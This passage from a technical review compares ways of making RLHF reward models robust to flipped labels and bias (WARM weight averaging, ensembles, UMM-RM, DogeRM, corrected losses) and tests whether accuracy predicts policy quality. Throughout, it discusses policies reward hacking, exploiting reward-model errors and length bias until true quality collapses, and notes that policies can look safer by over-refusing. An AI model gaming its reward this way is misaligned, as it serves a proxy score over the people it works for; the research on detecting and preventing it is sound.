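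If half the runs have learned a cue, a prediction ensemble averages effects of 1 and 0 and gets 0.5. Weight averaging first averages each of the two parameters to 0.5, so the cue's effect, which is their product, is 0.25. In general, if a share p of the runs has learned the cue, its effect is p in the ensemble and p² in the weight-averaged model.

| Share of runs that learned the cue | Effect in the ensemble | Effect after weight averaging |
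|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The full derivation assumes that the cues are independent, that each run either uses a cue or ignores it, and that the number of runs grows without limit. If memorising a wrong label depends on odd details that few runs pick up, weight averaging should nearly erase their effect. The ensemble should also weaken it, but by less, so the claim by Ramé and colleagues that the ensemble "simply memorizes the corrupted samples" is stronger than their formula supports.

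The experiment fits this account but doesn't establish it. The derivation contains no wrong labels, because every cue in it predicts the true answer. Applying its result about rare cues to memorised errors is therefore an interpretation, and nobody measured which cues the runs shared. Every run also trained on the same flipped labels, so the runs may have memorised many of the same ones.

Another weak point is the squared formula's assumption that cues switch fully on or off, which requires large differences between runs. WARM's runs start from the same parameters and should differ only slightly. If both parameters are 1.1 in one run and 1 in the other, the ensemble's effect is 1.105 and the merged model's is 1.1025. For such small changes in the parameters, averaging the weights is nearly the same as averaging the scores, which is how Ramé and colleagues explain why the two methods usually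 perform alike. The real models probably lie between these two cases, since the methods differed by up to about six points on flipped training labels but by no more than about two on everything else.

The argument is also implausible for deep networks. Ramé and colleagues suggest that with L layers the effect would be p to the power L. If this were literally true, a ten-layer network would keep only 35% of a cue that nine out of ten runs had learned, and merging would destroy much of what makes the model useful.

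Later work gives another reason for doubt. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a mathematics model into a reward model and found that the merged model was much better at judging mathematics, although only one of the two models had been trained specifically on it. Weight averaging can therefore preserve useful knowledge that the models do not share.

### Errors that every run learns

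The same formula predicts when weight averaging will fail. If annotators habitually prefer longer answers, every run can learn to reward length. Then p and p² are both 1, so averaging does not reduce the bias.

Weight averaging could even strengthen a bias that the runs share. Suppose every run rewards length, but only half have learned to recognise a subtle factual error. Length then has twice the effect of the factual cue in the ensemble, and four times the effect in the merged model. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each model relies mainly on length, WARM will probably do so too.

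Even random label flips might give the averaged models a shared error. In Wu's experiments, random flips strengthened a length bias that probably came from the language model or the training process, and the runs that WARM averages share both. Real labelling mistakes are often systematic, so the experiment with uniform flips tested the kind of noise that weight averaging handles best.

Shared pretraining makes it possible to average the weights of reward models, but it also limits how much their errors can differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They turned each version into five reward models. At the largest size, three billion parameters, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary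 pairs of summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The differences appeared when the answer that one reward model scored highest was selected from a set of new answers. Reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate that answer, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. The gap remained in larger models. WARM cannot average separately pretrained models, because their parameters do not correspond to each other.

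A prediction ensemble can combine any models that produce scores. *BaseReward* (2025) added a text-only model, built on a different language model, to an ensemble of reward models for text and images, and accuracy on text rose from 80.7% to 82.7%. Some of that gain may come from the added model's specialised training rather than its architecture. Combining different models also doesn't remove every error, since Eisenstein and colleagues found some that even their separately pretrained models shared.

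Training each run on labels from a different group of annotators could reduce the errors that the runs share. One group's bias would then affect only one run, so averaging should weaken it, but a bias common to all the groups would remain. Ramé and colleagues mention this extension but did not test it.

### UMM-RM: merging parts of one model

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside a single training run. Their method makes eight copies of some of a language model's internal layers, and each copy is called an expert. One expert processes all the text. For each word or word fragment, a small component called the router also selects two, four or six of the other seven. This design is called a mixture of experts. After training, the method averages the eight experts into one, so the finished reward model is the same size as the original. The experts begin as identical copies,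 which gives them the kind of shared starting point that WARM requires.

The shared expert has a weight of 0.75 in the average, and the other seven split the remaining 0.25. A final step uses 1,000 training pairs to adjust these seven weights, which start out equal. It probably changes them little, because if the optimizer is Adam, a common choice, 200 steps at the stated learning rate of 0.0001 would leave them within a few per cent of equal.

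The table compares standard training with the six-expert version on ordinary preference pairs. Fu and Xue did not flip any labels, so the results do not directly measure the effect of noise.

| Base model and test | Standard training | UMM-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmlessness | 38.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, helpfulness | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, WebGPT | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, harmlessness | 48.0% | 55.2% |
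| Pythia-1.4B, helpfulness | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, WebGPT | 50.8% | 57.8% |

The largest gains are over standard models that did no better than guessing. Two of those models were clearly worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with their training or a mismatch between training and test data. Qwen's 12-point gain on harmlessness only brings it up to the level of guessing. In the two cases where standard training clearly worked, UMM-RM gained 1.4 and 1.2 points. The helpfulness test has only 500 pairs, so its sampling error is about two points.

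Fu and Xue designed the method mainly to prevent reward hacking, and they tested this by training policies based on the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, scored the answers. When policies were trained with a standard reward model, the reward from that model kept rising while the larger model's score rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, the larger model's score peaked higher and fell less. The UMM-RM versions with four and six experts generally did better than both WARM and ensembles of four reward models.

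The larger model learned from the same preference data, though, so it may share some errors with the reward models it was checking. The comparison with WARM is also weak, because Fu and Xue averaged only three runs. Ramé and colleagues recommend six, and *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used six for its WARM baseline.

In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 nano judged answers from the trained policies. It rated six-expert UMM-RM better than standard training in 36.4% of cases and worse in 21.3%, with the rest tied. Against an ensemble that averages four models' scores, six-expert UMM-RM won 22.0% of cases and lost 17.6%, while the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. UMM-RM therefore seems to match a simple ensemble with less compute, but there is little evidence that it is better.

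### DogeRM: merging in knowledge

DogeRM uses weight averaging to add knowledge, not to reduce noise. Lin and colleagues started with a general reward model and an ordinary language model trained on mathematics or code, both derived from the same pretrained model. The merged parameters are

merged = 0.35 · language model + 0.65 · reward model

The score layer comes from the reward model alone, since the language model has none. The developer doesn't need to do any further training, but does need a small set of test pairs to choose the proportions.

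Merging the mathematics model MAmmoTH into a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reward model raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%. Accuracy on code also rose, from 78.9% to 84.1%, while accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. Training the original LLaMA-2 reward model further on a small set of mathematics preferences raised its mathematics accuracy only from 68.2% to 68.7%. Merging a newer mathematics model into a Mistral reward model raised mathematics accuracy from 55.0% to 85.0%.

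These gains are much larger than WARM's because the second model contributes new information. WARM's runs are all trained on the same preference pairs, so merging them can only make better use of those pairs. DogeRM does not address wrong labels in the reward model's own training data, and Lin and colleagues warn that the original model's biases may remain. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) applies the same idea to images by merging a text reward model with a model that can process them.

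### Costs of training and scoring

Fu and Xue measured the cost of several methods with TinyLlama, scoring 32 texts at a time on one graphics processor:

| Method | Training time | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | About 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Prediction ensemble of four | About 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Mixture of experts, not merged | About 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| UMM-RM | About 2 hours | 382 ms |

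This comparison does not include WARM, but its training and scoring times can be estimated from the method. Training three models to merge would take about three hours, and the merged model would score a batch as fast as a single model. In their main experiment, Ramé and colleagues trained ten models even when they merged only the best six, so all ten count towards the training time. The models can be trained in parallel on separate machines. Developers who already train several versions to find good settings could merge those versions with almost no extra computation.

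In a prediction ensemble, every model has to process every answer, and all the models have to fit in memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten separate reward models with two billion parameters each took up about 90 gigabytes, while ten score layers on one shared model took up 9.34 gigabytes. However, ensemble members that share nearly all their parameters are likely to share more errors.

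An ensemble requires extra computing resources, but it lets the developer see how much the models disagree. If five models score an answer at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −1.0, the developer can treat the average of 1.4 with caution, whereas a merged model returns only a single score. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that a plain average of the scores usually did about as well as formulas that penalise disagreement. Measuring disagreement also doesn't reveal an error that all the models share.

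## Whether a more robust reward model yields a better policy

A defence that adds a few points of accuracy to the reward model is only worth using if the policy then gives better answers. Some teams have tested this by training a policy with reinforcement learning. Others use the reward model to pick the best of N answers, or to label the policy's own answers for another round of training. The results also depend on who judges the answers.

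### Scores that rise without any gain

A reward model's own scores cannot show whether it selects better answers, as Wu showed with reward models trained on different shares of flipped labels. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 HH-RLHF prompts with a small open model, Gemma-3n-E4B, and used each reward model to select the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the selected answers improved as the number of candidates grew. With half the labels flipped, they did not improve at all, even though every reward model's own scores for its selected answers rose.

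The highest score would rise even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of four. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.77 and the best of 64 averages 2.34. A developer who watches only these scores therefore cannot tell a useless reward model from a good one.

### Policies built on flipped labels

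Wu measured the damage but did not test a defence. Wang and colleagues tested their loss, which puts the flip formula inside the standard loss. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, on preferred answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and from a dataset of Reddit summaries. Each fine-tuned model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, a reward model chose one, and GPT-5 compared it with the fine-tuned model's default answer. The table gives the chosen answer's win rate, first for standard training and then for the new loss.

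| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HH-RLHF | 80.0% → 81.4% | 78.3% → 78.9% | 69.7% → 72.6% |
| Llama, summaries | 79.4% → 82.8% | 76.4% → 83.2% | 69.1% → 77.5% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 63.4% → 67.6% | 55.5% → 61.8% | 43.9% → 58.2% |
| Qwen, summaries | 81.3% → 81.5% | 76.2% → 80.0% | 63.3% → 71.6% |
| Average | 76.0% → 78.3% | 71.6% → 76.0% | 61.5% → 70.0% |

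The average gain grew from 2.3 points to 4.4 and then 8.5, as expected of a method that counteracts flipped labels. The two older remedies helped less. The corrected loss was about a point worse than standard training on the original labels and three points better when 40% of the labels were flipped. Label smoothing stayed within two points of standard training throughout.

Wang and colleagues also tried larger models on UltraFeedback without adding flips. Compared with standard training, the new loss raised the win rate from 68.9% to 72.5% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.3% to 64.6% with Qwen-3-8B. The corrected loss reached 63.9% with Qwen, almost matching the new loss, but only 63.6% with Llama, which is below standard training. So a gain on one base model may not carry over to another.

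The same team applied the flip formula to DPO, which needs no reward model. Averaged over both datasets and all three flip rates, the win rate rose from 71.4% to 85.9% for Llama and from 65.9% to 79.4% for Qwen. Much of this gain had little to do with the added flips, since Llama's win rate on summaries rose from 72.2% to 86.3% even with the original labels. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin and doesn't correct for flipped labels, achieved about 70% of Llama's average gain, with a win rate of 81.8%, so ordinary DPO may simply have pushed the margins too far.

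Ramé and colleagues ran best-of-N tests of weight averaging with the original labels and again with 25% of them flipped. A fine-tuned model based on PaLM generated up to 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and another based on T5 generated up to 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts. A larger reward model, called the control model, evaluated the summaries. It ranked 80.1% of out-of-distribution pairs correctly.

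The average of six reward models chose better summaries than the most accurate single model. Judging by the plots, its lead in control score at large N was roughly 0.14 for PaLM and 0.35 for T5 with the original labels. With flipped labels, the lead nearly doubled, to roughly 0.25 for PaLM and 0.6 for T5. These differences are modest, since the scores ran from about 3 to 7.

Weight averaging also helped in reinforcement learning with reward models trained on flipped labels. The team trained a PaLM-XS policy with a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Policies trained with WARM earned higher control scores than those trained with a single reward model or an ensemble of two, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. The team used a stronger penalty for drift in these runs than in those with the original labels (0.01 instead of 0.003),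 so comparing the two sets of runs does not show how much harm the flips did.

Prediction ensembles can also protect a policy from flipped labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment, both to label the training pairs and to score the results. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to guide a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, through either best-of-N or PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

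The team focused on two cautious ways to combine scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. In the earlier example of five scores that average 1.4, the first method gives −1.0, and the second gives 0.68 if the penalty is half the variance. With and without flips, cautious scoring almost eliminated reward hacking in best-of-N and improved the result by up to 70%. With PPO, it always reduced reward hacking and beat a single reward model, and adding a small penalty for drift prevented the hacking without reducing quality. Apart from the flips, the labels used to train the smaller reward models match the large reward model's preferences exactly, so real annotators, with their habits and disagreements, would be a harder test.

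Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on safety, with label noise that varied from answer to answer. They trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF and used them to train two policies with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. The table compares CleanRM with standard training on the noisy labels, using three benchmarks: HarmBench, which tests how a policy responds to harmful requests; FFT, which covers factuality, fairness and toxicity; and DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts. Higher scores are safer.

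| Policy | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 → 0.794 | 0.287 → 0.515 | 0.595 → 0.750 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.522 → 0.696 | 0.399 → 0.582 | 0.463 → 0.575 |

These are large gains, but CleanRM used trusted labels that standard training did not have. SelectiveRM, which needs no trusted labels, raised Qwen's HarmBench score to 0.727, a gain nearly half as large as CleanRM's. A policy can also become safer by refusing more often, and a safety score does not measure whether it has become less helpful.

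### Gains on unaltered labels

WARM's best-known result comes from reward models trained on the original labels. Ramé and colleagues trained one policy with the average of six reward models and another with the single most accurate one. PaLM-L, the language model that had supplied the preference labels, chose the WARM policy's summaries over the other policy's 79.4% of the time.

The WARM policy had trained for 3,500 steps and the single-model policy for 3,000. The team chose the WARM policy because it had the highest win rate against the untrained starting policy, 99.8%. The choice of step matters because reward hacking eventually makes a policy worse, and it starts sooner with a single reward model. But WARM policies from a wide range of steps beat the single-model policy, even when the team averaged only two reward models.

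Shen and colleagues asked whether a reward model that does better on contrast tests also trains a better policy. They trained two copies of the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model on StackExchange questions with PPO, one using the standard reward model and the other using a more consistent one.

GPT-4 graded both policies on MT-Bench, a set of challenging questions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The policy with the more consistent reward model scored 3.89 instead of 3.44 on single questions and 3.18 instead of 2.39 on longer conversations. Human raters also judged the two policies' answers to 500 StackExchange questions:

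| Quality | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Only the difference in usefulness was statistically significant. The published examples suggest what the raters may have noticed. In one example, the question is whether "lemonade" is countable. The policy with the standard reward model answers that the word cannot refer to a single glass, but then recommends ordering "a lemonade" in a restaurant. The policy with the more robust reward model explains that the word is usually uncountable but can also mean a glass of lemonade.

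Relevance did not improve, which is surprising because a reward model that is better at matching answers to prompts should mainly discourage answers that miss the question. But relevance was already above 92%, so it had little room to improve.

The accounts of how the more consistent reward model was trained conflict. In the main account of the experiment, the team trained it on contrast pairs from StackExchange, and both results tables label it that way. The introduction to the experiment instead refers to the section on ConvexDA and RewardFusion, and an appendix names ConvexDA. Contrast pairs are more likely, because the description of the setup is specific and the tables agree with it. The gain therefore cannot be credited to ConvexDA. If the standard reward model was the published StackLLaMA one, as in the contrast tests, other differences in training could also have contributed to the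 gain.

### Judges that share the reward model's biases

If a reward model and a judge both give long answers higher scores, training will make the policy's answers longer and the judge will score this as an improvement. Most of the judges in these experiments have some connection to the reward model's training data.

| Experiment | Judge | Connection to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Reward model trained on the original labels | Same dataset |
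| Ramé and colleagues | PaLM-L, and a larger reward model | PaLM-L supplied the labels |
| Coste and colleagues | Larger reward model | It supplied the labels |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model | About half the training pairs have labels from a language model |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | No direct link |
| Shen and colleagues | People, and GPT-4 | No direct link |

A connection between the judge and the training labels does limited harm when researchers flip labels at random. The judge does not share the random errors, so it can still detect whether a defence has removed their effect. The connection matters more when the labels have a consistent bias. In Ramé's experiment, the reward models learned to imitate PaLM-L, which then judged which policy was better. The 79.4% therefore reflects PaLM-L's preferences, including any biases. People might have preferred the same policy by a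 smaller margin.

The RRM experiments by Liu and colleagues give an idea of how much a judge's bias toward longer answers can matter. The policy, Gemma-2-9b-it, wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model compared all ten pairs and picked the best and worst answers, which served as a preference pair for DPO. They ran this procedure separately with the standard reward model, RRM, and ODIN, an older method that separates length from quality.

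They tested the policies on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval-2, where a language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4. AlpacaEval-2 has two scores, the plain win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long.

| Reward model | MT-Bench | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.27 | 41.07% | 33.46% | 2,416 |
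| ODIN | 8.39 | 37.13% | 48.29% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 43.31% | 52.49% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 43.24% | 51.73% | 1,722 |

RRM raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2 from 33.46% to 52.49%, but raised its plain win rate by only 2.2 points. Most of the 19-point gain therefore reflects the correction for length, since the policy trained with RRM wrote answers that were 29% shorter. This is still an improvement if the judge unfairly favours long answers, because the policy won slightly more often with much less text. The size of the improvement depends on whether AlpacaEval-2 corrects for length by the right amount.

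ODIN's results show that a biased judge can also hide a real gain. The policy trained with ODIN scored four points lower than the one from standard training on plain win rate, but almost 15 points higher on length-controlled win rate.

On MT-Bench, ODIN scored slightly higher than RRM, and RRM without its ties scored higher than both. These differences are at most 0.13 points and may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that RRM's broader approach beats a method aimed at length alone. Both methods beat standard training by more than a point. RRM improved more in the second turn (6.33 to 7.87) than in the first (8.02 to 8.70).

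Selecting answers with RRM changed the results even more than training with it. Picking the best of 64 answers with RRM instead of the standard reward model raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.52% to 62.82% and the plain win rate from 57.62% to 63.03%. The answers RRM chose averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for those the standard model chose.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

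Developers would save much computation if they could choose a reward model by its accuracy, without training a policy. The best support for doing so comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained policies with six reward models. FasTEN and NDX are two other methods for learning from noisy labels.

| Reward model | R-squared | HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | HarmBench, LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.652 | 0.665 | 0.522 |
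| FasTEN | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.611 |
| NDX | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.635 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.648 |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.667 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, and also on FFT and DAN. The size of the improvement is harder to predict from R-squared. FasTEN raised R-squared by 0.081 over standard training, and Qwen's safety score rose by 0.024. TrainRef and SelectiveRM differ by only 0.002 in R-squared, but by 0.022 in Qwen's safety score. The reward models and benchmarks also all concern safety, so the test data matched the policy's task unusually closely.

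A simple calculation gives an idea of how much accuracy should matter. Suppose that the scores of a policy's answers to a prompt and their true quality together follow bell curves, with correlation ρ. The share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly is then

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

and best-of-64 raises the true quality by 2.34 · ρ standard deviations. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 and a gain of 1.38 standard deviations. At 72%, the gain is 1.49, and at 75% it is 1.66. Two extra points of accuracy, a typical result for a defence, should therefore improve the outcome of best-of-N by about 8%.

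Test accuracy predicts which reward model will yield a better policy only if the test pairs resemble the answers the policy writes, and often they do not. Ramé's less accurate reward model picked the better summaries when T5 wrote the candidates, but the accuracy ranking came from summaries by PaLM models. The more accurate model's small lead on PaLM summaries apparently did not carry over to T5's.

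Ordinary accuracy also failed to predict Shen and colleagues' result. On StackExchange, training on contrast pairs raised accuracy only from 67.3% to 67.9%, and the calculation above would predict an improvement of about 3%. Response consistency rose much more, from 50.1% to 60.9%. If this was the reward model that trained the better policy, the contrast test detected a useful difference that ordinary accuracy missed. But with only two policies to compare, it is too early to treat consistency as the better predictor.

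Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because the penalty for drift depends on the scale of the scores. With the same bell curves, the gain in true quality is

gain = ρ · √(2D)

standard deviations, where D measures how far the policy has drifted (it is the average of the logarithm in the penalty term). If noisy labels halve all the scores but leave their order intact, the policy drifts only a quarter as far and gains half as much. Halving the penalty's strength β would restore both. A defence that merely widens the margins could therefore appear to produce a better policy, when a developer could have achieved the same result by weakening the penalty.

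A difference in the scale of the reward scores probably doesn't explain the main results. Ramé and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for both WARM and the single reward model. Shen and colleagues used a penalty that adjusts automatically to control drift. Pan and colleagues used GRPO, which normally divides the scores by their spread within each group, so shrinking all of them equally makes no difference.

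The formula also implies that the gain keeps growing as the policy drifts, but in practice the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-N hardly tests this because its drift is small, at about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. In Ramé's reinforcement learning runs with the original labels, the plotted drift reached about 1,000, and the control scores eventually collapsed. A reward model that performs well in best-of-N may therefore still fail in reinforcement learning.

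A reward model can also become more resistant to reward hacking without becoming more accurate. When Ramé and colleagues averaged ten reward models instead of six, the collapse came later but the policy's best performance did not improve. They suspect this is because the four additional models were less accurate.
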